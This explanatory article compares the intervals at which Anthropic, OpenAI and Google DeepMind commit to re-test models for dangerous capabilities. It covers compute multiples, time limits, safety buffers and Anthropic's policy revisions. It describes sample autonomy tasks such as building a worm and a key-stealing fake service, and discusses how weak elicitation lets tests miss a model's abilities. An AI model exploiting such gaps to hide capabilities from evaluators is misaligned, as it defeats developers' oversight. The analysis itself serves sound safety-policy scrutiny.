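# How often Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to reassess their models for dangerous capabilities

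## What an assessment interval is and how it is measured

An assessment interval is the amount of growth or time that an AI developer allows between assessments of its models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) set such intervals in the safety frameworks they published in 2023 and 2024. Each company chose a multiple of growth after which it would run new tests, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a limit in months.

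The tests look for a few abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

### Why a developer has to choose when to test again

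A test result applies to the model as it was on the day of the test, and models change. During training, which can last months, the unfinished model may already have abilities that its predecessor lacked. That matters even before release, because a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). After release, the developer keeps tuning the model and connecting it to tools, and users find better ways of prompting it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives one reason for testing more often: advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run.

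A developer could run some tests every day, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model and mark the answers. But a full assessment also needs people. In the biology part of its assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, Anthropic scored the model on a public benchmark of biology questions, tested whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and ran trials of how much it helped novices. People have to design such trials, recruit participants and judge the results, then do the same for the other dangers the assessment covers.

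The staff time an assessment takes is hard to quantify, but it appears to run to weeks. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reports that a three-month cycle pushed its teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. The written results are also long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers several models, the section on models that might act against their developer's intentions runs from page 17 to at least page 83.

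So developers tend to use both quick and slow tests. OpenAI described a growing set of automated evaluations that keep pace with its releases, and slower "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated tests measure the right things. An interval clause can apply to either kind of test, or it can make the timing of the slow tests depend on the results of the quick ones.

### What the tests have to catch

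The tests look for capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by studying the paths through which a model could cause severe harm and determining the minimum capabilities it would need to play a part in that harm (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open new ones. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach High and during development for models that reach Critical. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree,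 to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

The interval matters because a developer wants to learn that a threshold is near before a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" for this purpose, and Dragan and colleagues wrote that the company would run them often enough to have notice before a model reached the threshold. A long interval is tolerable when the last tested model was far below the threshold and risky when it was close. (How much room to leave is the question of the safety buffer, which Anthropic's first policy took up.)

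All of this assumes that the test showed what the model could do, and it may not have. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test whether or not it could answer them. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Evaluators may use a version of the model that seldom refuses, tune it for the task, give it tools, or wrap it in software that lets it plan and act over many steps (scaffolding). OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may later turn out to do. If that is right, and it seems hard to dispute, an assessment can go out of date without any change to the model's weights if somebody discovers a better way of using the model.

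### The three frameworks and their versions

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic published its framework first, in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic still described its policy as a "voluntary framework" in July 2026.

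Since the companies published the first versions of their frameworks, California has passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law does not necessarily make every promise in the older documents a legal duty. Anthropic, for example, uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy.

The companies have revised the frameworks at very different rates:

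| Date | Company | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 1.0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First version |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 1 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 2 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | 3.0 |
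| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | 3.4 |

Two entries may soon need newer versions added. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 framework when it classed the company's new model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that Google had raised its security level for three types of capability and added tiers below some of its existing thresholds, which suggests a revision later than version 3.0.

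### Effective compute

The most obvious measure of a model's growth is the computation used to train it, which the developer knows before training starts. More computation has generally produced more capable models, but this measure leaves out improvements in training methods. A company that finds a better algorithm can train a stronger model with the same amount of computation, and a rule based only on computation would register no growth.

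Effective compute is a measure of scale that counts both. If a developer doubles the training computation, and better algorithms make each unit of it go twice as far, effective compute has grown fourfold. The two factors multiply:

$$\text{growth in effective compute} = \text{growth in computation} \times \text{growth in algorithmic efficiency}$$

The first factor is known from records, while the second is an estimate, typically of how much computation the old method would have needed to match the new one's performance. The estimate can depend on which measure of performance is used, so two careful people could reach different numbers for the same model. Each company has handled this in its own way.

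In the original frameworks the multiple that called for a new assessment was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind.

Suppose the last model a developer assessed has an effective compute of 100 units, the next will finish training at 1,000, and the clause covers models still in training. With a multiple of two, tests are due when the new model passes 200, 400 and 800. With a multiple of four, only one test is due, at 400, since the next would come at 1,600. With a multiple of six, only one test is due, at 600, when the model has 50% more effective compute than at the fourfold test.

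One can also turn a multiple into a rough length of time. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it takes

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

months to grow by a factor *m*. Anthropic uses an illustrative baseline in a footnote to its 2026 policy: three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, or ninefold growth in a year. At that pace a twofold increase takes a little under four months, a fourfold increase between seven and eight, and a sixfold increase almost ten. The same footnote works out what double the rate of progress would mean. Two years' growth would fit into one, giving a factor of 81 (nine times nine), and each of those periods would halve. These are only illustrations, since real growth comes in jumps as companies start and finish large training runs. Still, they show what a compute clause has going for it: when progress speeds up,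 the tests come sooner, and nobody has to amend the document.

### Why some clauses also count months

Effective compute, when calculated from pretraining, leaves out improvements made to a model afterwards. Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training enhancements are changes that make the model more capable after pretraining, including fine-tuning on particular tasks, better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and the software that turns a chat model into an agent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that these can improve a model's capabilities substantially. Many of them need little computation, and a better prompt needs no training at all. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while this measure of effective compute stayed the same.

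A time clause is a crude remedy. It requires the developer to test again after a set number of months, on the assumption that enhancements have accumulated. Anthropic acknowledged this in version 2.2 of its policy, explaining that it counted calendar time because it did "not yet have a metric" to estimate the effect of the enhancements more precisely. The interval is the same whether engineers spend it building a powerful new agent or doing almost nothing, and unlike a compute clause, it doesn't trigger testing sooner when research speeds up. Its advantage is that an outsider who knows the date of the last assessment can tell when the next is due without access to the company's estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

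The boundary between the two clauses is also less clear than it probably looked in 2023. Developers now put substantial computation into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. If a company counts this computation towards effective compute, the compute clause covers some of what the time clause was meant to cover. If it counts only pretraining, the time clause has to cover all of it.

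### The parts of an interval clause

Comparing such clauses requires knowing the multiple, the number of months, the models covered, the test due and its deadline, and the verb used, which shows how firmly the company has committed itself. Each of these can make a large difference, as an example from outside the three companies shows. Naver, a South Korean internet company, wrote in its AI Safety Framework that its goal was to have its AI systems evaluated every quarter for the risk of losing control of them. It added that the systems "will be assessed" before the three months were up if their performance had increased sixfold.

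Naver aims to evaluate its "AI systems" every three months and says it "will" evaluate them after a sixfold increase in performance, for which it suggests the amount of computing as an indicator. Because the quarterly evaluation is only a goal, Naver could miss one without breaking its commitment. The sixfold increase is most naturally read as starting from the last evaluation, although Naver's sentence does not specify this. "AI systems" could mean everything Naver runs or only what it has released. The evaluation is for loss of control, so the clause alone would not require a test for help with weapons.

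Companies themselves distinguish commitments from goals. Anthropic wrote that the safety goals in its 2026 roadmap "are not hard commitments but rather public goals". Even a firm commitment is hard to check if its trigger is vague. Amazon's framework says the company will re-evaluate deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities", but Amazon decides which updates are major, so an outsider would have trouble showing that it had skipped a required evaluation. Magic, a company that builds coding models, uses a benchmark score as its trigger. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it develops such models much further or releases them. Anyone who could run the benchmark on the model could check whether it had passed that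 threshold.

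## Anthropic in 2023: every fourfold increase and every three months

Anthropic wrote version 1.0 of its policy with advice from ARC Evals, which later became METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine could offer. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

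Anthropic promised to put its ASL-3 security measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. To keep that promise, it had to recognize during training that a model was approaching ASL-3. The policy's Evaluation Protocol describes how it planned to do so.

### The two clauses

Under the protocol, Anthropic "will conduct an evaluation of its models" for the capabilities of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if the increase happens in the middle of training. It will also evaluate them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

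"Will" is a firm verb, but the sentence leaves a good deal open. It gives no starting point for the fourfold jump and no deadline for finishing a test once it is due. Nor is it obvious that a finished model which nobody is fine-tuning still needs a test every three months. In Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the following May, the company described its practice more exactly: it tested models that had reached four times the compute of the most recently tested one, and it re-tested its most capable model every three months. (The missing deadline came up again in October 2024, when Anthropic conceded that it had finished one round three days late.)

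Both clauses apply, so the next assessment is due when the first of the two limits is reached. At the illustrative pace of ninefold growth a year, the three-month limit would be reached twice before the fourfold limit was reached once. The fourfold limit matters most during a large training run, when a company can use well over four times the compute of its last tested model within weeks.

Anthropic also allowed for evaluation in stages. It could begin with a simple multiple-choice test and go on to a thorough one only if the model scored highly, so a fairly small round of testing could meet the clause. But Anthropic also wrote that it had to test with something close to its best elicitation techniques, and it committed to fine-tuning unfinished models before testing them. Without fine-tuning, a model halfway through training might fail a task only because it had not yet learned to follow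 instructions.

### Measuring a fourfold increase

The policy defines effective compute as roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic proposed to estimate this by tracking how capabilities scale, and gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in turn:

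$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A lower loss means better prediction. Loss tends to fall smoothly as computation grows, so a developer can plot loss against computation for models trained with an older method, then read off the curve how much computation that method would have needed to match the new model's loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.05. Then

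$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{20}$$

and a fourfold increase in effective compute shows up as a fall in loss of about 7%. An error of 1% in measuring the loss would move the estimate of effective compute by more than 20%. That is enough to decide whether a model counts as 3.5 times its predecessor or 4.2 times.

Test-set loss also fits the definition imperfectly, because the definition includes improvements from fine-tuning and loss on ordinary text would largely not reflect them. The three-month clause therefore has to cover those improvements.

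Small models also make growth in effective compute harder to determine. Developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Suppose such a model used three times the computation of its larger predecessor and ended with the same loss. Effective compute would not have grown if estimated from loss, but it would have grown at least threefold if the company multiplied the computation it used by a factor for better algorithms. Anthropic's wording favours the loss-based estimate, but it gives loss only as an example, and the policy contains no worked calculation to show which method applies.

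### The safety buffer

Even with a perfect measure, a developer that tests at intervals can overshoot the capability level it is concerned about. Anthropic said this could happen because models come in discrete sizes, testing them mid-training takes effort, and serious tests probably require fine-tuning, which makes them slow. It therefore planned for its tests to trigger at a somewhat lower capability level. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of sixfold effective compute, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

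Let T be the effective compute at which a model first triggers the tests. The level of concern is then 6T. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model that has almost reached T, and nothing triggers. The next test falls due just before 4T, and this time the model triggers it. From there the model can still grow by a factor of

$$\frac{6T}{4T} = 1.5$$

before it reaches the level of concern. Most cases are kinder. If the last test came at half of T, the next is due at 2T, and the model could triple in effective compute before it got into trouble.

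With a buffer *b* and an interval *k*, the room left in the worst case is *b*/*k*. A twofold interval with the same sixfold buffer would leave a factor of three. The sixfold interval that Google DeepMind chose in 2024 would use up the whole buffer.

How much time a factor of 1.5 gives testers depends on the training run. A run that reaches 10T after 100 days at a steady rate passes 4T on day 40 and 6T on day 60, so the testers have 20 days. If the run is twice as large and takes just as long, they have ten. A thorough assessment appears to take weeks, so the margin looks thin for large, fast runs, which need it most. Anthropic could pause training until the results came in, but the buffer was meant to make that unnecessary.

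### The 50% pass mark

Anthropic has to convert a buffer stated in effective compute into a score on an actual test. The policy shows how for one danger, a model's ability to act and survive on its own. An appendix lists five sample tasks, including exploiting a flaw in a mock web service and building a worm that spreads to undefended machines. Anthropic wanted tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

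The model gets ten tries at each task and passes if it succeeds at least once, because Anthropic expected that somebody could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten. A model reaches the warning level if it passes at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. Anthropic wrote that it chose this "conservative 50% threshold" to implement the safety buffer.

As a detector this is reasonably sensitive. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of passing a given task:

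$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If that held for all five tasks and the tries were independent, the model would set off the warning about three times in four. A slightly better model would be much less likely to go undetected.

The appendix doesn't explain why a 50% success rate would put a model sixfold short of the level of concern. That would require knowing how scores rise with effective compute beyond the largest model yet trained, and Anthropic offered no such curve. The policy is also inconsistent about the 50% figure. The appendix treats it as the early warning, but the main text makes it part of the definition of an ASL-3 model, which would leave no buffer between the warning and the danger. Readers were still unsure about this in 2024, after Anthropic had begun to speak of "red lines" and "yellow lines". On the forum page *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*,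 one commenter guessed that red might mean actual ASL-3, with yellow at least sixfold lower.

### What the buffer has to absorb

The worst-case calculation assumes that the tests trigger at T. Weak elicitation breaks this assumption. If the testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, the tests might not trigger until the model has reached, say, 1.3T. Call this factor *e*, and let *d* be the growth that takes place while tests are running. The scheme holds only if

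$$4 \times d \times e \le 6$$

so that *d* and *e* multiplied together come to no more than 1.5. If the model grows by 30% during testing, the tests can be late by only about 15%. Post-training enhancements draw on the same allowance. Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one that has the dangerous abilities already or could acquire them through post-training that costs less than 1% of its training, so a good agent program that somebody writes the month after a test can count against the result.

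Whether testers can elicit models' capabilities well enough was disputed from the start. In the forum post *RSPs are pauses done right*, evhub (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, accepted that tests could miss things. He thought the problem was solvable for tests of capability, but was much less confident about tests of whether a model is safe. A commenter objected that, where misuse is the danger, testers need methods as good as anything people will come up with later. I see no way around this objection in principle. A developer can only hope that later methods will add less capability than its remaining buffer allows for.

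The buffer would also fail if capability jumped suddenly. Another commenter on the same post called the policy an outline for a fuller one and summed it up as "run evals, have safety buffer, assume continuity". A warning at T is informative about 6T only if capabilities grow continuously. If a model gains the warning-level skill and the dangerous one almost together, a test at 0.9T would detect neither and a test at 3.6T would detect both. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2024 that each new generation of models had brought abilities that were hard to anticipate. It hoped that the scaling laws leading to dangerous capabilities would prove smooth, which would let it predict when those capabilities might appear.

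Without such predictions, nobody can check the size of the buffer. Anthropic acknowledged this in October 2024, when it reported that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer of sixfold or any other size. The company could at least estimate the fourfold interval, but the sixfold buffer that justified it was closer to an intention.

### What followed a triggered test

If a model set off a test, Anthropic's next step depended on whether it had the security measures for the next level ready. If it did, it would activate them and carry on training. If it did not, it would pause training and analyse the model, with four possible outcomes:

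| Case | What Anthropic finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level | Builds new tests and updates the policy before it resumes training |
| 2b | The model is close to the next level | Keeps training paused until it has defined that level and put its security measures in place |
| 2c | The model has already passed the next level | Locks down the weights at once, and senior staff decide whether the danger merits deleting them |
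| 2d | A released model is more capable than its tests showed and can trigger them after all | Stops offering it to new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks |

Case 2a deserves the most suspicion, because it lets a company that wants to resume training conclude that its own alarm was false. It also requires a finding that the buffer was larger than sixfold, which Anthropic had no reliable way to measure. However, Anthropic could change the policy only with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body set up to oversee the company's public mission). Anthropic also had to publish the change before acting on it, so outsiders would at least have known about it.

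For a model that had overshot altogether, as in case 2c, Anthropic promised a detailed post-mortem and a prompt change to the policy, and suggested that the change could be more frequent or thorough evaluations. Case 2d relies more on the three-month clause, since re-testing a released model with newer methods is the obvious way to discover that earlier tests had underrated it. Anthropic expected the buffer to usually prevent it from having to withdraw a model from existing customers.

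### Why four

In an early online discussion of the policy, a reader asked why Anthropic had chosen a fourfold increase in compute. The reader accepted that good evaluations take substantial effort, but worried that at very large scales a lot could go unnoticed within a fourfold increase. The reader wanted to know, for example, what a model with three times the training compute of GPT-4 could do. The compute clause would not have required a developer to test such a model if the last one it tested was the size of GPT-4.

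Neither the 2023 policy nor the *Reflections* of May 2024 explains why the number is four rather than three or five. The policy does explain why it can't be very small, because tests are slow and need fine-tuning, and why it must be smaller than the buffer, but those limits leave a wide range. Computing costs alone would hardly have ruled out a shorter interval, since Anthropic capped the autonomy tests at roughly $1,000 an attempt, and ten attempts at each of five tasks would cost about $50,000. Staff time was more likely the constraint.

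Anthropic wrote that higher safety levels may warrant more frequent and rigorous evaluation, such as testing at every twofold increase. It also mentioned a more conservative buffer, to allow for the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation. Testing at every twofold increase would double the number of tests over any long stretch of growth and raise the worst-case margin from 1.5 to 3. Anthropic did not commit to either change, or say when or at which safety level it might make them.

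In 2024, Anthropic argued more generally for fixed numbers. It said that deciding in advance which test results would be intolerable protects a company from commercial pressure to relax its standards, even if the thresholds are "somewhat crude or arbitrary". The argument was about test scores, but it also applies fairly well to the interval between tests. A company that has to defend its choice of a fourfold increase has less discretion over when to test than one that tests when it thinks best.

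### The Claude 3 assessment

Anthropic first ran the full protocol on Claude 3, announced in March 2024. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) describes the tests as part of the "regular risk assessments" that the policy required, but does not mention the fourfold or the three-month clause. The fourfold clause more likely prompted them, since Anthropic's *Reflections* cites the Claude 3 tests directly after describing the company's practice of testing at four times the compute of the last tested model. Anthropic ran several rounds, including some on versions from earlier in training, but gave no dates, so an outsider could not tell whether three months had passed between rounds.

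The testers used a version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, that seldom refused requests. It failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks and so stayed below the warning level. One task was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal access keys. The model passed a simplified version of this task, in which the testers had removed the need to register a misspelled web address. It also fine-tuned a small language model but could not get training of the full-size one to work across several processors.

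For biology, the model would reach Anthropic's warning level if it raised the accuracy of people below expert level by more than 25% compared with using Google alone, or if it scored 25% better than Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of questions. It did neither. People using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time, while those using it with safeguards showed no change. For cybersecurity, the threshold was success in at least two of six classes of expert task, along with a judgement by security researchers that the model showed real insight. Opus scored 30% on one task, but only with substantial hints. Anthropic classed the whole family as ASL-2.

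On some experimental questions about biological design, Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1. Anthropic took this as a sign that it might not have drawn out the model's full ability, and said the extra margin in its thresholds allowed for this. But that margin already had to cover fourfold growth between tests and further growth during them. The card doesn't show how much effective compute a 25% improvement in biology scores represents, so readers can't tell how much of the margin was left.

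### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessment

On 20 June 2024 Anthropic released results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* states that the model outperformed Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the fourfold compute threshold for the full protocol. Anthropic tested it anyway, "even if not formally required", because the company was still learning how often to run such tests and had made separate promises to governments about testing before major releases.

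The tests covered the same three areas but used redesigned evaluations. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release, and METR made an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. Anthropic found that the model's capabilities had risen in areas relevant to risk but stayed below its thresholds, and classed the model as ASL-2. If the model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to convene a council of staff and outside experts to decide whether it needed more intensive tests or stronger protections.

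One result in the addendum counts heavily against relying on the compute clause alone. On an internal test of fixing bugs and adding features in real open-source code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus 38%. Anthropic used a similar kind of coding test to judge dangerous autonomy, so a skill closely related to one of the dangers had improved by two-thirds within a single interval. Effective compute may be a poor predictor of that skill, in which case a threefold interval might have missed the improvement too, so the result doesn't show that four was the wrong number. A company could test how well compute predicts the skill by forecasting such scores before each training run, then shorten the interval or change the measure whenever a model beat the forecast by a wide margin. The policy called for internal forecasts before each run, but only to inform executives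 and the board.

In the addendum, Anthropic did not mention the requirement to test every three months. It had tested Claude 3 before announcing the model in March, so unless it tested again in the spring, another test was due by June, whatever the estimate of effective compute.

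## Anthropic in 2024 and 2025: fourfold or six months

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced its first policy with version 2.0, which kept the fourfold limit, lengthened the three-month limit to six months and split the testing into two steps. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model had changed enough to need a full round of tests, called the comprehensive assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

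### The preliminary assessment

Under version 2.0, Anthropic "will routinely test models", starting with preliminary assessments of new and existing models "as needed". The purpose is to find out whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. A model meets that description if at least one of these is true:

- It does notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defines as an increase of fourfold or more in effective compute.
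- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated.

If neither is true, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member who oversees the policy) can still order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

Version 2.0 measures the fourfold increase from the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, whereas the 2023 clause gave no starting point. This also prevents a series of small upgrades from avoiding assessment. Suppose the last comprehensively assessed model has an effective compute of 100 units and Anthropic then releases models at 200 and 300. Neither is large enough to need a comprehensive assessment, but the baseline stays at 100, so an assessment is still due at 400.

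The six-month criterion is worded as an amount of improvement, but Anthropic measures it in calendar time, so a model is due for reassessment even if nobody at the company is tuning it.

Version 2.0 is less clear about models that are still in training. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The new clause omits that explicit promise. It covers "new and existing models" but doesn't specify whether a half-trained model counts as new. It probably does, since Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and a footnote treats a fourfold increase as the default limit on further training after an assessment.

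### The comprehensive assessment

In 2023 Anthropic specified tests in advance, and a model stayed at its safety level unless it triggered one. Version 2.0 instead requires the company to make a case that the model is unlikely to reach any capability threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements. If Anthropic cannot make that case, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

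The case has four parts. Anthropic maps the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm. It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It shows that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get useful results from a version without safety training. It also makes informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation will improve the results before the next comprehensive assessment.

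The forecasts matter most for the interval between assessments, because a finding that a model is safe has to hold until the next one. Anthropic also said it left some headroom in case someone fine-tuned the model, or stole it and improved it, in the months after testing. It admitted that the effects of such changes are very difficult to estimate.

Version 2.0 had capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks, for which Anthropic promised an "ongoing assessment" with tests either before or after a model's release. The interval clause therefore set no deadline for Anthropic to judge whether a model had become dangerous in cybersecurity.

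Anthropic wrote that the tests and the decision that follows "should ideally be concluded within about a month" of the model becoming notably more capable. This deadline is not firm, but the 2023 policy had none. Anthropic also did not commit to pausing training during that month. For example, a training run might grow steadily over 100 days to ten times the effective compute of the last assessed model. It would pass the fourfold mark on day 40 and reach seven times by day 70, when the decision would be due.

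The staff who test the model write up the results in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model is far enough below the thresholds. If they choose to release it, they first share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### A new definition of effective compute

Anthropic also changed what the multiple measures. In 2023, it gave a model's loss on a test set as an example of how to estimate effective compute. Version 2.0 ties the estimate to skills relevant to the capability thresholds. A *K*-fold increase means that a pretrained model improves on relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would if Anthropic trained it with *K* times as much computation.

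The multiple still comes from a scaling curve, as it did with loss, but Anthropic planned to measure performance on a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. This is an improvement on general text prediction, since a model can get much better at programming while its overall loss hardly moves. But the answer now depends on the weights. Suppose a new model's gains are worth a sixfold increase in computation for coding and a twofold increase for science, and the company averages the two on a logarithmic scale. With equal weights the result is

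$$6^{0.5} \times 2^{0.5} \approx 3.5$$

and no comprehensive assessment is due. With 70% of the weight on coding it is

$$6^{0.7} \times 2^{0.3} \approx 4.3$$

and one is. Anthropic published no weights in the policy. It called the whole method an open research question and said that it might replace effective compute with a similar measure.

The definition refers to a *pretrained* model, so on a narrow reading, only the six-month criterion or the officer's discretion covers skills learned through later reinforcement learning. But the first criterion mentions only performance on automated tests, which Anthropic could run on the finished model, so a broader reading is also possible.

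### What went wrong in the first year

Before publishing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the old policy. It found four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said its teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation.

Anthropic had also replaced the five sample tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the old text required an update. It considered the new tasks a stronger test. The old test had room for improvement because five tasks make a small sample. A model that can pass 60% of all tasks of a given kind will still fail at least three out of five about a third of the time, and so stay below a 50% pass mark.

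Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic named two that can greatly change a result: chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and the testers keep the best attempt.

Finally, the evaluations in one domain that Anthropic did not name were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered this acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might be needed later.

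Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a blog post from the same day, gives a milder account. Anthropic wrote that standard techniques might have drawn out "slightly better model performance", but left out the problem with the buffer, which was probably the most serious of the four findings. A three-day delay makes little difference to risk, whereas the buffer was Anthropic's stated reason for thinking a fourfold interval was safe.

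Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, publicly disputed Anthropic's finding that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), he quoted Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3, in which the evaluators expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the new policy conceded in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation, but said the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them. Stein-Perlman had already accepted this second point, so the disagreement was about Anthropic's wording. The employee's version is more informative than the official one, because it shows that missing much of the model's ability was tolerable only while the model was far from the thresholds.

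### Why Anthropic chose six months

Anthropic said that a three-month cycle took time away from more thorough tests and work on better methods, which is plausible. If a full round takes about a month, as Anthropic hoped, testing takes up a third of the year on a three-month cycle and a sixth on a six-month cycle. The people who run the tests are probably the ones who would otherwise improve them. The missing elicitation techniques are also what one would expect from a rushed team.

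Anthropic gave no figures for staff time, however, and crowding alone doesn't show that six months is the right interval. The company could have kept a quick automated check every three months and run the slow tests every six. The preliminary assessment in Version 2.0 is a suitable quick check, but Anthropic set no date for it.

The policy does contain figures that show how much can change in six months. A footnote estimates the average annual growth of leading AI models between 2018 and early 2024: 4.2-fold from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and, by an informal estimate, threefold from post-training enhancements. The first two multiply to about twelvefold a year, and all three to about 35-fold. If those rates continued, models would grow by these factors:

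| Time since the last assessment | Computation and algorithms | With post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 7 months | 4.2 | 8.0 |

At this pace, the fourfold and six-month limits fall at nearly the same time, since computation and algorithms alone produce fourfold growth in about 6.8 months. Total growth uses up almost all of the old sixfold buffer in six months and exceeds it after another month of testing.

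These are industry averages, and Stein-Perlman suspected that threefold was too high for post-training. Even so, doubling the time limit loosened the commitment substantially. Three months of growth at the full rate would have left more than half of the buffer unused.

### The end of the sixfold buffer

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the buffer with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, along with the informal forecasts. It said it dropped the buffer because specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

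Anthropic reasonably withdrew a number it could not measure, but the buffer had also capped the testing interval. Without it, nothing in the policy explains why a fourfold increase is safe and an eightfold increase is not. The justification for the interval now depends on each assessment's forecast, which Anthropic described as informal and hoped to make more reliable over time.

A critic at SaferAI, a non-profit, called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer. He thought the vagueness made the procedural checks very important, but that they amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

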